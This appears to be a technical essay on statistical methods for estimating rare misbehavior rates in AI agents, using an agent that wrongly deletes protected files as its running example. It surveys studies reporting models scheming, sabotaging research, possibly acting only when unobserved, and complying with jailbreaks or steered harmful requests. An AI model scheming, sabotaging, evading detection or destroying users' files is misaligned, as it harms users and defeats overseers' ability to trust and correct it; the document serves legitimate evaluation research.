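With 15 runs per variant, the formula gives a value above 100%, so the results are consistent with every tidying job carrying a one-in-500 risk. Ruling that out would take 100 clean variants, or 1,500 runs. For rare behavior, a laboratory usually can't do enough runs to classify each variant, so the average rate across variants is a more practical target.

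### How the interval for an average rate narrows

A laboratory can estimate an average rate without classifying variants, but the precision of the estimate still depends mainly on the number of variants. The best fit to the four folders gave a general rate of about 1% and an intraclass correlation, ρ, of about 0.02. These values imply a standard deviation between scenarios of 1.4 percentage points. The next table combines these values with the variance formula from the previous section and the t multiplier for J − 1 degrees of freedom.

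| Variants | 95% margin with 50 runs each | 95% margin with unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | ±2.5 points | ±1.7 points |
| 10 | ±1.4 | ±1.0 |
| 20 | ±0.93 | ±0.66 |
| 50 | ±0.56 | ±0.40 |
| 100 | ±0.39 | ±0.28 |
| 400 | ±0.19 | ±0.14 |

With five variants, the margin is 2.5 times the rate. The standard error falls only with the square root of the number of variants, and the t multiplier is 2.78 for five variants, compared with 1.98 for 100. The margins in the top rows are rough, because scenario rates for a rare behavior are usually skewed.

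Unlimited runs on 20 variants give a wider interval than 50 runs on each of 50 variants, so the laboratory needs to decide how to divide its budget between variants and runs.

### The best number of runs per variant

A new variant costs something to write, check and set up. Let c_v be that cost and c_r the cost of one run. A budget B pays for J variants with K runs each, where

B = J × (c_v + K × c_r).

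From the previous section, the variance of the estimated rate is (σ_b² + σ_w²/K)/J, where σ_b² is the variance between scenarios and σ_w² the variance within them. Replacing J with B/(c_v + K × c_r) gives

variance = (σ_b² + σ_w²/K) × (c_v + K × c_r) / B.

When multiplied out, only two of the terms contain K: σ_b² × c_r × K, which grows with K, and σ_w² × c_v/K, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so K² = (c_v/c_r) × (σ_w²/σ_b²). Since σ_w²/σ_b² equals (1 − ρ)/ρ, the best number of runs per variant is

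K = √[(c_v/c_r) × (1 − ρ)/ρ].

If a variant costs as much as 50 runs and ρ is 0.02, K is √(50 × 49), or about 50. At $0.89 per agent run, the figure from the section on run counts, such a variant costs about $45. The budget affects only the number of variants, not K. The table shows what a budget worth 10,000 runs buys at different values of K.

| Runs per variant | Variants | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
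| 10 | 167 | 0.27 points |
| 25 | 133 | 0.21 |
| 50 | 100 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 67 | 0.21 |
| 500 | 18 | 0.35 |

Halving or doubling the best K raises the standard error by only about 6%. A rough estimate of ρ from a small pilot is therefore enough, because a fourfold error in ρ changes the calculated K by only about a factor of two.

When variants take fewer resources to produce, each needs fewer runs. If a model can write and check a scenario with as much compute as two runs, the best K is about 10. Rarer behavior calls for more runs per variant, because ρ shrinks with the rate when the relative spread between scenarios stays the same. At a rate of 0.1%, ρ would be about 0.002 and K about 160. Most variants would then have no hits, which is acceptable for estimating an average.

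Miller gives a simpler rule that ignores costs, which is to add runs until the run-to-run variance, divided by K, is small compared with the variance between questions. In his example of evenly spread difficulty, K must be well above 2. With ρ at 0.02, K would have to be well above 49, and a laboratory that followed the rule would spend money on runs that it could have spent on variants.

Some evaluators already run each scenario fewer times so that the same effort covers more scenarios. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, normally uses five runs per scenario but used three in an experiment with perturbed inputs.

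### Generalizability theory

Yarkoni's argument applies to wording, tools and agent software as well as to folders, and each adds its own error. Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, handles all these sources of error together. A condition that varies between measurements, such as the folder or the wording, is called a facet. The analyst estimates how much variance each facet and each combination of facets contributes, then runs a decision study, which calculates how the error would change with more levels of any one facet.

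Suppose that rates differ between folders with a standard deviation of 1.4 points and between wordings with one of 0.7 points. Ignoring interactions and run-to-run noise, the standard error is

√(1.4²/number of folders + 0.7²/number of wordings).

If the laboratory uses one instruction on 400 folders, the error is 0.70 points, nearly all of it from the single wording. Writing a different instruction for each folder reduces the error to 0.08 points without adding scenarios.

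Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied the theory to public results for agents on 22 benchmarks. Their facets include the tasks and the scaffold. They wanted to know whether a benchmark would rank models in the same order under new tasks and scaffolds. Their reliability coefficient runs from 0 to 1. For n_i tasks and n_a scaffolds it is

σ_M² / [σ_M² + σ_IM²/n_i + σ_MA²/n_a + σ_e²/(n_i × n_a)].

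Here σ_M² is the variance between models, σ_IM² measures how much the models' relative standing changes from task to task, σ_MA² measures how much it changes from scaffold to scaffold, and σ_e² is the remaining variance. Adding tasks shrinks the σ_IM² and σ_e² terms in the denominator but not the σ_MA² term. Most of the nine benchmarks in the main dataset had results from only two scaffolds, and the rest had three. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised the coefficient by at most 0.097.

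Spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one helped more, raising reliability from 0.44 to 0.75 in a projection by Hardy and colleagues. The analogous step for the deletion study is to have several authors or generators create folders instead of asking one of them for more. However, the benchmarks measure whether agents succeed at tasks, and the variance components for misbehavior could be quite different.

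A reproduction rate is also harder to generalize than a ranking. A scaffold that raises every model's score equally does not change their ranking, so Hardy and colleagues leave that effect out of the formula. The same scaffold would raise the deletion rate, so a laboratory that reports a rate has to include the effect in its error.

Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, provides a simple decision study. He asked eight models about 15 outcomes, such as shutdown or the loss of memory between conversations, using five prompt formats with five repeats of each. In the five models that gave enough usable answers, 87.6% of the variance that distinguished one model from another depended on the format. The coefficient for generalizing across formats was 0.348. Because the error variance shrinks in proportion to the number of formats, reaching 0.80 would take

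5 × (0.80/0.20) × (0.652/0.348) = 37.5,

or 38 formats. A laboratory that phrased all its scenarios in one way would not have discovered any of this.

Wording does not always matter so much. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 models rate transcripts of school mathematics lessons and found that the choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15% of the error. A laboratory therefore has to measure which facet dominates for the behavior it is studying.

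Those measurements need data on many levels of each facet. Gringras estimated a coefficient of 0.251 for a combined safety score from five models, four benchmarks and four ways of running the models, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879. His decision study projects 0.51 for 12 benchmarks and eight ways of running the models, but the starting estimate is so uncertain that the projection is little more than a guess. A pilot with four folders and two wordings would give the laboratory a similarly uncertain estimate.

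### How many scenarios published evaluations use

Ruan and colleagues write that earlier studies of scheming, including Anthropic's 2025 study of agentic misalignment (Lynch and colleagues), used a few dozen scenarios at most. If 36 independent scenarios all produced the behavior, the lower confidence limit on the share of scenarios that produce it would be 92%. But scenarios written by one team reflect its ideas about what provokes a model, so 36 of them provide less evidence than 36 independent ones, and the limit applies only to scenarios that the team might have written.

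Newer sets are larger, though they often cover many behaviors. Petrova and Burden's 904 scenarios test 37 behaviors, an average of about 24 each. A model that handled all 24 scenarios for one behavior correctly could still fail in up to 12% of similar ones. Petrova and Burden do not state how many times they ran each scenario, so a reader can't tell whether a failure with a 5% chance per run would have appeared. The benchmark of overeager coding agents described in the first section had 500 scenarios with about 15 runs each, and Wang and colleagues mostly ran each model three times on 108 rebuilt incidents.

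Rates in these studies moved a great deal between scenarios and conditions:

- Petrova and Burden's average score, across 24 models on a scale from 1 to 5, was 2.56 for protecting private data and 4.83 for behaving properly when aware of a test. These are different behaviors, so the gap is an upper guide to how far variants of one behavior might differ.
- In Ruan and colleagues' scenarios, telling the agent that its actions were under observation raised the scheming rate of o1 from 71% to 76%. A detailed hint in place of a light one raised it from 71% to 98%.
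- Claude 3.7 Sonnet schemed in 76% of runs with only a goal, but in 63% in a setup that added a light hint to pursue the goal. A laboratory that used just one of these setups would have had no sign of the other result.
- Gringras compared direct questions with a scaffold that splits each question among several calls to the model. On identical sycophancy questions, the scaffold lowered the safety score of Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Llama 4 by 18.8 points.

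The last result means that scenarios which are hard for one model may be easy for another. *EVA-Bench* has the same pattern on a smaller scale. In all 22 combinations of domain and metric, some scenarios were disproportionately hard for particular models, and this accounted for 4% to 18% of the variance in scores. If the laboratory picks its folders by running one model, the set will be fitted to that model's failures, and comparing it with another model on the same folders will tend to make the first look worse.

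### One faithful scenario or many looser ones

A laboratory could build dozens of rough scenarios in the time it takes to build one faithful one. But some of the incidents that Wang and colleagues rebuilt caused harm only after the researchers added a missing product detail. A hundred rough versions of a tidying job could all omit the detail that matters, such as how the engineer's software shortens long conversations, and would then all produce a misbehavior rate of zero.

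Souly and colleagues focused on making their test environment realistic. They inspected the requests that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sends to its server, and copied its tools and its handling of long conversations. To check the copy, they ran ordinary tasks from their own institute's use of Claude Code through it, then asked models to tell the resulting transcripts from the real ones. The best model was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. However, all the models they asked still rated the sabotage scenarios as more test-like than real use.

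Large scenario sets are less realistic. Ruan and colleagues had people rate 40 of their scenarios from 1 to 4. The agents' roles scored 3.88, but the suitability of the tools scored 2.93 and the solvability of the tasks 2.70. If an agent can't finish its task honestly, it may take a shortcut more because the task is impossible than because of any tendency that would appear in real use.

One faithful scenario is enough to show that the reported deletion can happen or to measure its rate in the engineer's own setup, and looser scenarios cannot replace it. When estimating the general rate, having few variants increases the standard error (SE), and unrealistic variants shift the average by some amount b, so the typical total error is √(SE² + b²). With the values used above and 50 runs per variant, the standard error is 0.63 percentage points for ten faithful variants and 0.20 for 100 loose ones.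 The loose set is more accurate if b is less than √(0.63² − 0.20²), or about 0.6 points, which is more than half of the 1% rate.

By that arithmetic, loose variants can be quite wrong and still give the better estimate. But the laboratory can calculate the standard error from its own runs and can't calculate b, so the interval from 100 loose variants will look precise whatever b is.

Souly and colleagues' design is a useful compromise. They described each scenario by four factors: the purpose of the research, the task, whether the work would change the tested model itself, and whether a user was present. They then built more sets of scenarios with a factor removed or replaced, for example by dropping the threat to the model. This keeps the realistic environment and tests which features matter, although every set still covers the same kind of workplace. An automated grader flagged some runs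 as sabotage, but every flagged run that people reviewed was a false alarm. Souly and colleagues warn that they tested a limited set of scenarios, and that a model might sabotage research only when confident it wouldn't be caught.

The laboratory can also build both kinds of variant and compare their rates. With ten faithful variants and 100 loose ones, the difference in rates has a standard error of about 0.66 points, so the comparison would reliably detect a bias only if it were well over one point. Even if the loose variants missed the behavior entirely, the difference would be only one point, and the comparison would probably not detect it.

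## Estimating very low rates by sampling where the behavior is likelier

At a rate of one in 10,000, collecting 100 hits takes about a million ordinary runs, which would cost about $890,000 at the $0.89 per agent run used earlier. A laboratory can collect hits much faster by sampling where the behavior is more common. The share of hits in such a sample is higher than the rate in ordinary runs, so the laboratory has to know how much more likely its procedure made each hit and correct for it.

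### Rerunning from a saved state

Suppose that on one tidying scenario the agent first writes a list of files to delete, and that in 2% of runs a protected file is on the list. The agent usually corrects the list before acting, but in 5% of these cases it deletes the file. The deletion rate is then

p = P(reach the state) × P(act | state) = 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001,

where the state is the moment when a protected file is on the list, and P(act | state) is the probability of a deletion in a run that has reached it.

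In 1,000 ordinary runs, the laboratory can expect one deletion and about 20 runs that reach the state. For each of these 20 or so runs, it saves the prefix (the recorded part of the run up to that point), the folder, and the condition of the tools. It then reruns the model 50 times from each saved state. These 1,000 reruns produce about 50 deletions.

The 50 deletions give an estimate of 5% for P(act | state). Reporting 5% as the overall deletion rate would overstate it fiftyfold. The reruns can't be used to estimate P(reach) because they all start after the agent has reached the state. That estimate comes from the 1,000 original runs, including the 980 or so that never reached it. A laboratory that takes its 20 states from logs already filtered for trouble doesn't know how many runs they came from, so it can't calculate the overall rate.

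The 50 deletions are also less informative than 50 independent ones, because they come from only 20 states. The instruction to keep the records may be far back in the conversation in some states and recent in others. If P(act | state) varies between states with a standard deviation equal to its average, the design effect for 50 reruns per state is about 3.6, so the 50 deletions are worth about 14 independent ones.

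The number of states also limits how precisely the laboratory knows P(reach). If M is the number of saved states, H the number of hits in the reruns, and c the standard deviation of P(act | state) divided by its average, the relative standard error of the estimated rate is approximately

√[(1 + c²)/M + 1/H].

With 20 states, 50 hits and c = 1, the error is 35%. Ordinary sampling would need about 8,300 runs for the same precision, compared with 2,000 here, and the reruns are shorter because they start partway through. Making ten times as many reruns from the same 20 states would only reduce the error to 32%. Making 1,000 more ordinary runs to get 40 states, with 25 reruns from each, would reduce it to 26%.

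The choice of state determines how much the method reduces computation. If every run reaches the state, reruns from it produce the behavior almost as rarely as full runs do. If the state is the moment just before the deletion command executes, almost every rerun leads to the deletion, but 1,000 ordinary runs produce only one such state to save. The best choice lies between these, with P(reach) and P(act | state) both moderately small.

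Two mistakes can bias the result:

- Saving only states that led to a deletion selects the more dangerous ones. With c = 1, the average P(act | state) among such states is 10% instead of 5%, which doubles the estimated rate.
- The calculation covers only deletions that pass through the chosen state. If the agent sometimes empties the whole folder without writing a list, those deletions are missing, and the product is a lower limit on the total rate.

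The laboratory should also use the same model version for the original runs and the reruns. A later section covers rerunning real conversations with a new model, which also starts from recorded prefixes but serves a different purpose.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting extends this method to several states in sequence. Suppose a harmful outcome requires four steps, and the agent takes each with a probability of 10% once it has taken the one before. The overall rate is then one in 10,000. The laboratory makes 1,000 runs from the start, and about 100 take the first step. It saves the states those runs reached, picks starting points from them at random for another 1,000 runs, and repeats this through the final step. Multiplying the shares of runs that took each of the four steps estimates the overall rate.

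The laboratory would see about 100 successes at each step, so the relative standard error is 9.5% for each share and about 19% for their product. Ordinary sampling would need about 278,000 runs for that precision, compared with 4,000 partial runs here. The 19% is a best case, because many later runs may descend from a few early states and share their peculiarities.

*Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026), a paper on simulating network failures, describes two ways to set the levels. In fixed-level splitting, the researcher chooses them in advance and, whenever a run reaches one, saves everything needed to restart the simulation from that point. In adaptive splitting, the algorithm sets each level from the results so far, typically by keeping a fixed fraction of the runs, those that have progressed furthest.

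Adaptive splitting needs a score that ranks unfinished runs by how close they are to the event. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* points out that training a model to score runs perfectly is itself a difficult rare-event problem, because the training data would contain hardly any events. Its method uses a rougher score, which may only track a condition associated with the failure. In splitting, a rough score wastes runs but need not bias the estimate, as long as the final step counts hits by the laboratory's own criterion.

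### Prepared states and clean records

Tests of dangerous capabilities often use a variant of this method in which researchers construct the intermediate states instead of saving them from real runs. Phuong and colleagues (2024) divided tasks into milestones and prepared a starting state before each one. They ran each of two Gemini 1.0 models ten times from each state. On one task with four milestones, both models failed every time.

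Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, asked what such a record implies about an agent that can try many times. The answer depends on what the agent loses when it fails. In their model, an agent must pass k milestones in order, and a failure may send it back to the start or only cost it that attempt. If it always goes back to the start, they prove that

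P(completes the task within B attempts) ≤ (B − k + 1) × p₁ × p₂ × … × p_k,

where pᵢ is the probability of passing milestone i in one attempt. The agent can finish only with an uninterrupted series of k successes. Such a series can end at B − k + 1 different points, and at each of them it has a probability of at most the product of the pᵢ.

The argument resembles the rule of three when applied to Phuong and colleagues' record of 40 failures in 40 attempts, where an attempt is one try at one milestone. Suppose the four success probabilities make the task as easy as possible while still giving that record a 2.5% chance. They are then equal and satisfy (1 − p)⁴⁰ = 0.025, so p = 8.8% and their product is about one in 16,600. Multiplying this product by B − 3, where B is the number of attempts, keeps the risk of completion below 1% for up to 169 attempts. A computer-assisted proof raises this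 limit to 185. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same 40 failures support a limit of only 10 attempts.

The required number of tests also depends on this rule. To show with 97.5% confidence that the risk within a million attempts is at most one in 10,000, a test with four milestones needs about 1,200 failures in a row if the agent always starts over, and about 16 million if it keeps its progress. These counts exclude the work of building the prepared states.

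Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues assume that the agent can't skip milestones or find another route. They also assume that its chance of passing each milestone, whatever has happened before, is no higher than in the tests from prepared states. They call this the transport assumption and stress that the tests don't check it.

In their counterexample, a hidden feature present in 5% of sessions makes the agent pass both milestones of a two-step task, and the agent passes neither without it. Tests from prepared states give 5% for each milestone, which multiply to 0.25%, but the true rate is 5%. States saved from real runs avoid this error if they include the feature, because a run that has passed the first milestone then carries the feature with it, and its reruns nearly always pass the second. For a tidying agent, the feature could be that the software dropped an instruction from a long conversation,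 which a short prefix written by the laboratory would not reproduce.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling increases the number of hits by changing what the laboratory samples instead of where the runs begin. Let P be the original distribution and Q the one the laboratory actually samples from. Each run xᵢ gets a weight that corrects for the difference, and the estimated rate is the weighted number of hits divided by the number of runs:

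wᵢ = P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ), and estimate = (1/n) × Σ hᵢwᵢ,

where hᵢ is 1 for a hit and 0 otherwise. The estimate is unbiased because the Q in the denominator cancels the probability of drawing x: the sum of Q(x) × [P(x)/Q(x)] × h(x) over all x is the sum of P(x) × h(x), which is the original rate.

In a small example with the four folders from the first section, P is the share of real jobs that resemble each folder. The laboratory assigns each of 10,000 runs to one of the four folders at random, with equal probability. The table uses the expected numbers of hits.

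| Scenario | Share of real use (P) | Share of laboratory runs (Q) | Weight | Hits | Weighted hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small folder, short session | 80% | 25% | 3.2 | 0 | 0 |
| The engineer's folder | 15% | 25% | 0.6 | 5 | 3.0 |
| Instruction in a settings file | 4% | 25% | 0.16 | 25 | 4.0 |
| Long session | 1% | 25% | 0.04 | 70 | 2.8 |
| All four | 100% | 100% | | 100 | 9.8 |

The estimate is 9.8/10,000, or 0.098%, the same field rate as in the first section. If the laboratory had drawn 10,000 jobs in their real proportions, it would have seen about 10 hits, for a relative standard error of 32%. The weighted estimate has one of 16%. An effective number of hits summarizes the gain:

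(Σw)²/Σw², summed over the hits.

The 100 weighted hits are as informative as about 38 ordinary hits (9.8²/2.55), which would take about 38,000 runs to collect.

### How a few large weights ruin the estimate

If the laboratory gave the small folder only 1% of the runs because it had produced no hits, the folder's weight would be 80. Suppose deletions do happen on such folders, once in 10,000 runs. The chance of seeing one in 100 runs is only 1%. The other 99% of the time, the estimate comes out near 0.098%, slightly below the true 0.106%. When a hit does occur, it adds 80/10,000, or 0.8 percentage points, and the estimate is about eight times too high. The effective number of hits then falls to 1.3, even though the laboratory has counted more than 130.

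The estimate is still correct on average over many repetitions, but a laboratory runs the experiment only once. Its hits will probably include none with a large weight, and the calculated standard error will look small. Excluding the small folder would be worse, because deletions there could never appear and no number of runs would correct the estimate.

A standard protection is to draw a share λ of the runs from the original distribution P, which keeps every weight at or below 1/λ. With λ at 10%, the small folder would get at least 8% of the runs and its weight would be at most 10.

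### Concentrating on inputs that fail

The four-folder example assumes that the laboratory already knows which scenarios are dangerous. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) developed a procedure for finding them from the runs. They took school mathematics problems, replaced the names and numbers with blanks, and generated about 100,000 versions of each problem. They wanted to estimate each model's average failure rate over all versions.

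Failures were concentrated in a few versions. In one problem, about 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, an open model run at low reasoning effort, occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. The procedure first fills every blank at random. After each of ten rounds, it shifts the probabilities toward the values that appeared in failed versions, using importance weights to correct for the earlier shifts. The researchers then mix in 10% to 50% of the original distribution to limit the weights, and calculate the weighted failure rate.

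For most combinations of model and problem, this method needed less than half as many runs as ordinary sampling to reach the same width of confidence interval. The largest saving, a factor of 156 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one problem, depended heavily on the definition of failure. The researchers sampled several answers to each version of the problem and counted a failure only if the majority vote was wrong. The saving was 156-fold with 16 votes, 2.75-fold with eight, and almost nothing (1.06-fold) with four. Voting removes occasional errors and leaves those that a particular input causes consistently, which are the ones this method can target.

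This limits the method's use for an agent's rare misbehavior, where the event of interest is a single bad run rather than the result of a vote. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method may work less well on single answers, or when failures are spread widely over the inputs. It saved almost nothing on one problem where Gemini failed on 2.6% of versions. They used small models and, to keep the experiment feasible, drew repeatedly from 16 to 40 stored answers per version instead of generating new ones each time. Most of the failure rates they estimated precisely were between 0.01% and 0.1%, above the 0.001% that corresponds to "five nines" reliability.

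### Sampling from an altered model

A laboratory can also keep the input fixed and change the model. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered models so that they complied with harmful requests more often, then sampled from the altered versions. They weighted each output by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

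Suppose one choice leads to a deletion with probability 0.1% in the original model and 20% in the altered one. In 500 runs of the altered model, about 100 end in a deletion, each with a weight of 0.001/0.2, or 0.005. The estimate is 100 × 0.005/500 = 0.1%, with a relative standard error of about 9%. Ordinary sampling would need about 125,000 runs to match this precision.

Grading errors don't shrink in the same way. A run without a deletion has a weight of 0.999/0.8, or about 1.25, so one false positive counts as much as 250 real hits. A grader with a false-positive rate of 0.5% would wrongly flag about two of the 400 clean runs and add 0.5 percentage points to the estimate, as it would in ordinary sampling. People checking the flagged runs should therefore start with those that have the largest weights.

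Angell and colleagues altered the models with activation steering. Activations are the numbers that a model computes internally while processing text. The researchers averaged the activations separately over safe and unsafe examples, then added a multiple of the difference between the two averages to the model's activations as it generated its answer. More steering produces more hits but makes the altered model less like the original.

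The difference matters more for longer outputs, because the weight of an output is the product of the probability ratios for all its tokens. Suppose each token's ratio varies independently, with a standard deviation of 0.1 on a logarithmic scale. Under a normal approximation, the effective sample is about 37% of the runs with 100 tokens, 1.8% with 400, and one run in 22,000 with 1,000. To limit this loss, Angell and colleagues can switch back to the original model after a set number of tokens, since later tokens then have a ratio of exactly 1. They can also blend the two models' probabilities at every token. An automatic search on a tenth of the requests chooses the amount of steering, the switching point and the blend.

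They tested five small and medium-sized open models on 313 harmful requests. Estimates from 1,000 weighted samples per request generally agreed with estimates from 10,000 ordinary ones, and across their experiments they report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. However, the comparison excluded any request for which ordinary sampling had found no harmful answer. Some of their estimates are far below one in a million, which 10,000 ordinary samples can't confirm.

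The method also showed that the rate can change greatly with the wording of a request. The researchers had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to provoke a harmful answer. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million with the original wording to 19% with the most dangerous rewording.

The method has serious limits for the tidying agent. It requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial API don't have. Angell and colleagues tested the method only on single answers from models that don't reason first. They give a formula for conversations, in which the weights multiply across turns, but an agent's run can contain thousands of tokens. Rerunning from a saved state needs no weights, so it is more practical for long runs.

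### Estimates from internal activations

Importance sampling still requires some samples that show the behavior. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) asked whether a laboratory could estimate a rate without seeing any. They studied a simplified problem, estimating how often a small model outputs a particular target token when it receives random tokens and always outputs its most probable next token.

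Miller suggested reading a token's probability directly, which gives the chance of one output on one fixed input. In this method, the input determines the model's output, so the probability is over inputs instead.

Wu and Hilton chose target tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, which they measured by running the models on about 4.3 billion inputs. Each method could use only about 65,000 model calls, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of the targets even once. They compared two kinds of method:

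- Importance sampling over inputs, which searches for token sequences that make the target more likely and then weights the results.
- Activation extrapolation, which records activations for ordinary inputs and uses them to model how often the target would win.

The better extrapolation method splits each recorded activation into a part that points toward the target token and a remainder. It then pairs every part with every remainder, so n inputs give n² artificial activations (about 4.3 billion from 65,000 inputs), and counts how many would make the model output the target. The estimate is accurate only if the two parts are independent. In Wu and Hilton's tests, extrapolation and importance sampling both beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best.

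*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) uses the same models and inputs with a new method and a new way of scoring estimates. The method applies adaptive splitting to activations. It scores each activation by how close the target token's logit is to being the highest, discards the lowest-scoring activations, and copies the rest. It then moves each copy randomly, keeping its score above the current threshold and favoring values that are plausible under a distribution fitted to ordinary activations. The estimate is the product of the fractions of activations that survive each threshold.

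Parulekar and Liu's scoring ranked the methods differently from Wu and Hilton's. Wu and Hilton's measure of error is undefined when a method returns exactly zero, so they adjusted every method's outputs with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which a laboratory would not know in practice. Parulekar and Liu's measure stays finite at zero and can penalize underestimates more than overestimates. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, and the 2024 extrapolation method overestimated the probabilities, especially for those tokens. The new method was closer to the truth on average, but its errors varied more from token to token.

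When underestimates and overestimates were penalized about equally, the new method had the lowest error on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with the 2024 extrapolation method on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the extrapolation method did better because it tends to overestimate. A laboratory deciding whether a catastrophic failure is rare enough to accept might therefore prefer the extrapolation method, despite its lower accuracy.

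Both studies test settings much simpler than an agent that deletes files. The models have at most four layers, the inputs are random tokens, and the event is a single token. The new method can also reach activations that no actual text would produce. The reference values are uncertain too, because a one-in-a-billion token appears only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, giving a relative standard error of about 48%. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certified limits on harmful behavior.

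### Finding a case and estimating a rate

A laboratory can also search for a prompt that triggers the behavior, by rewording the instruction until the agent deletes protected files or by using an automated attack. A verified success shows that the behavior can occur, but even many successes do not show how often it does.

Suppose the search finds a wording on which the agent deletes files in 30% of runs. If one real job in 10,000 uses similar wording, those jobs add 0.003 percentage points to the field rate. If one in 100 does, they add 0.3 points, three times the total rate in the running example. The search provides no evidence about which frequency is closer to the truth, because it selected the wording for its effect, regardless of how often people use it.

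Wu and Hilton note that any search method can become a form of importance sampling if the laboratory can calculate the weights. That requires knowing how likely each prompt is to appear in real use and how likely the search is to produce it. Both probabilities can be calculated for random tokens, but nobody knows the probability of a real user's exact wording, and an automated attack may produce text that no user would write. The forecasting methods in the next section avoid this problem by starting from prompts drawn at random from a known source.

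A search can fail to find a behavior even when its rate is above zero. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a function that turns any input into 256 binary digits that look random. No feasible search could find an input that produces a particular output, but treating the digits as random gives an estimated probability of one in 2²⁵⁶ for that output.

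## Forecasting rare behaviors from smaller samples

A laboratory can draw a random sample of inputs from a known source, measure how close each one comes to causing the misbehavior, and use the riskiest ones to forecast how bad the worst input will be in a much larger set. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published a method for doing this in 2025. Anthropic's summary, *Forecasting rare behaviors*, motivates the method with the example of a jailbreak (a technique for getting around a model's safety training) that fails in thousands of test attempts but works after perhaps a million in real use.

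### Three measures of risk across many queries

Jones and colleagues call each input a query, which for an agent is a whole scenario. At scale, a few queries with high elicitation probabilities often account for most of the risk. Suppose 99,999 tidying jobs each carry a one-in-a-million chance of a wrongful deletion, and one job carries a 50% chance. On average, the 99,999 jobs together produce about 0.1 deletions and the single job produces 0.5.

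Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches:

Pr[p(x) ≥ Q(n)] = 1/n, where x is a query drawn at random.

Q(100) is then the 99th percentile. A sample of 1,000 jobs contains enough information to estimate it, but not Q(100,000), which has to come from a forecast. Three measures of risk depend on these values:

- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries. The forecast for it is Q(n).
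- Behavior frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold τ. It equals 1/n′, where n′ is the number for which Q(n′) = τ.
- Aggregate risk is the probability of at least one hit when each of n queries runs once, or 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Worst-query risk and aggregate risk can differ widely. If 100,000 jobs each had a 0.01% chance of a deletion, the worst-query risk would be 0.01%, but the aggregate risk would be above 99.99%.

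### Fitting a line to the ten highest scores

The method has four steps:

1. Convert the elicitation probability of each of the m evaluation queries to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. The score rises with p and can take any value, while p must stay between 0 and 1.
2. Rank the scores and estimate the survival probability S of each, which is the share of all queries that score higher. A standard estimate for the i-th highest is i/(m + 1).
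3. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, to the ten highest scores by ordinary least squares.
4. Set S to 1/n and solve for the score, which gives ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a. Converting back gives Q(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))).

Suppose the developer changes the agent so that it no longer loses the instruction to keep files during long sessions. The laboratory draws 1,000 jobs at random from the product's logs and measures the new version's deletion rate on each. The ten highest rates are 2.0%, 1.2%, 0.90%, 0.70%, 0.55%, 0.45%, 0.36%, 0.30%, 0.25% and 0.22%. Their scores run from −1.36 down to −1.81, and the fitted line has a = −5.09 and b = −13.76. For 100,000 jobs, log n is 11.51, so the forecast score is −0.44 and the forecast probability is 21%.

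| Number of jobs | Forecast of the highest deletion rate on any one job |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.1% |
| 10,000 | 8.7% |
| 100,000 | 21% |
| 1,000,000 | 37% |

The same line gives the behavior frequency. About one job in 13,500 should have a deletion rate above 10%, and about one in 6 million a rate above 50%. To forecast aggregate risk, Jones and colleagues simulate n queries. They draw most of the elicitation probabilities from the evaluation sample and those in the top 1/m from the line.

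### Why the tail might be straight

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. One of its main results is that, under fairly general conditions and after rescaling, the maximum of many independent draws approaches one of three distributions. One of the three is the Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of exceeding x is

S(x) = 1 − exp(−exp(−(x − μ)/β)),

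where μ sets the location and β the spread. For large x the inner exponential is tiny, and 1 − exp(−ε) is close to ε when ε is small. So S(x) is close to exp(−(x − μ)/β), and

log S(x) ≈ −x/β + μ/β,

which is a straight line. It also applies to single scores. The chance that the highest of k scores exceeds a very high value is about k times the chance that one score does, so the two logarithms differ only by a constant.

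On this line, −log Q(n) follows a power law in n. In the example, it shrinks by a factor of 1.57 each time the number of jobs grows tenfold.

Jones and colleagues argue by analogy that elicitation scores belong to the Gumbel family, since the theory doesn't establish it. In model training, error falls as a power law in the amount of computation. Trying more queries and keeping the worst is also a kind of optimization, so they expect a similar law. The analogy makes the straight line plausible, but only tests can show whether it holds.

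### How accurate the forecasts were

The main tests concerned misuse. For each of 19 hazardous substances, a model without safety training wrote up to 100,000 queries meant to elicit instructions. Jones and colleagues split these into evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They tested two Claude models and the corresponding base models, which had not been trained to act as assistants. For speed, they usually scored a query by the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a keyword within it, which takes a single pass through the model.

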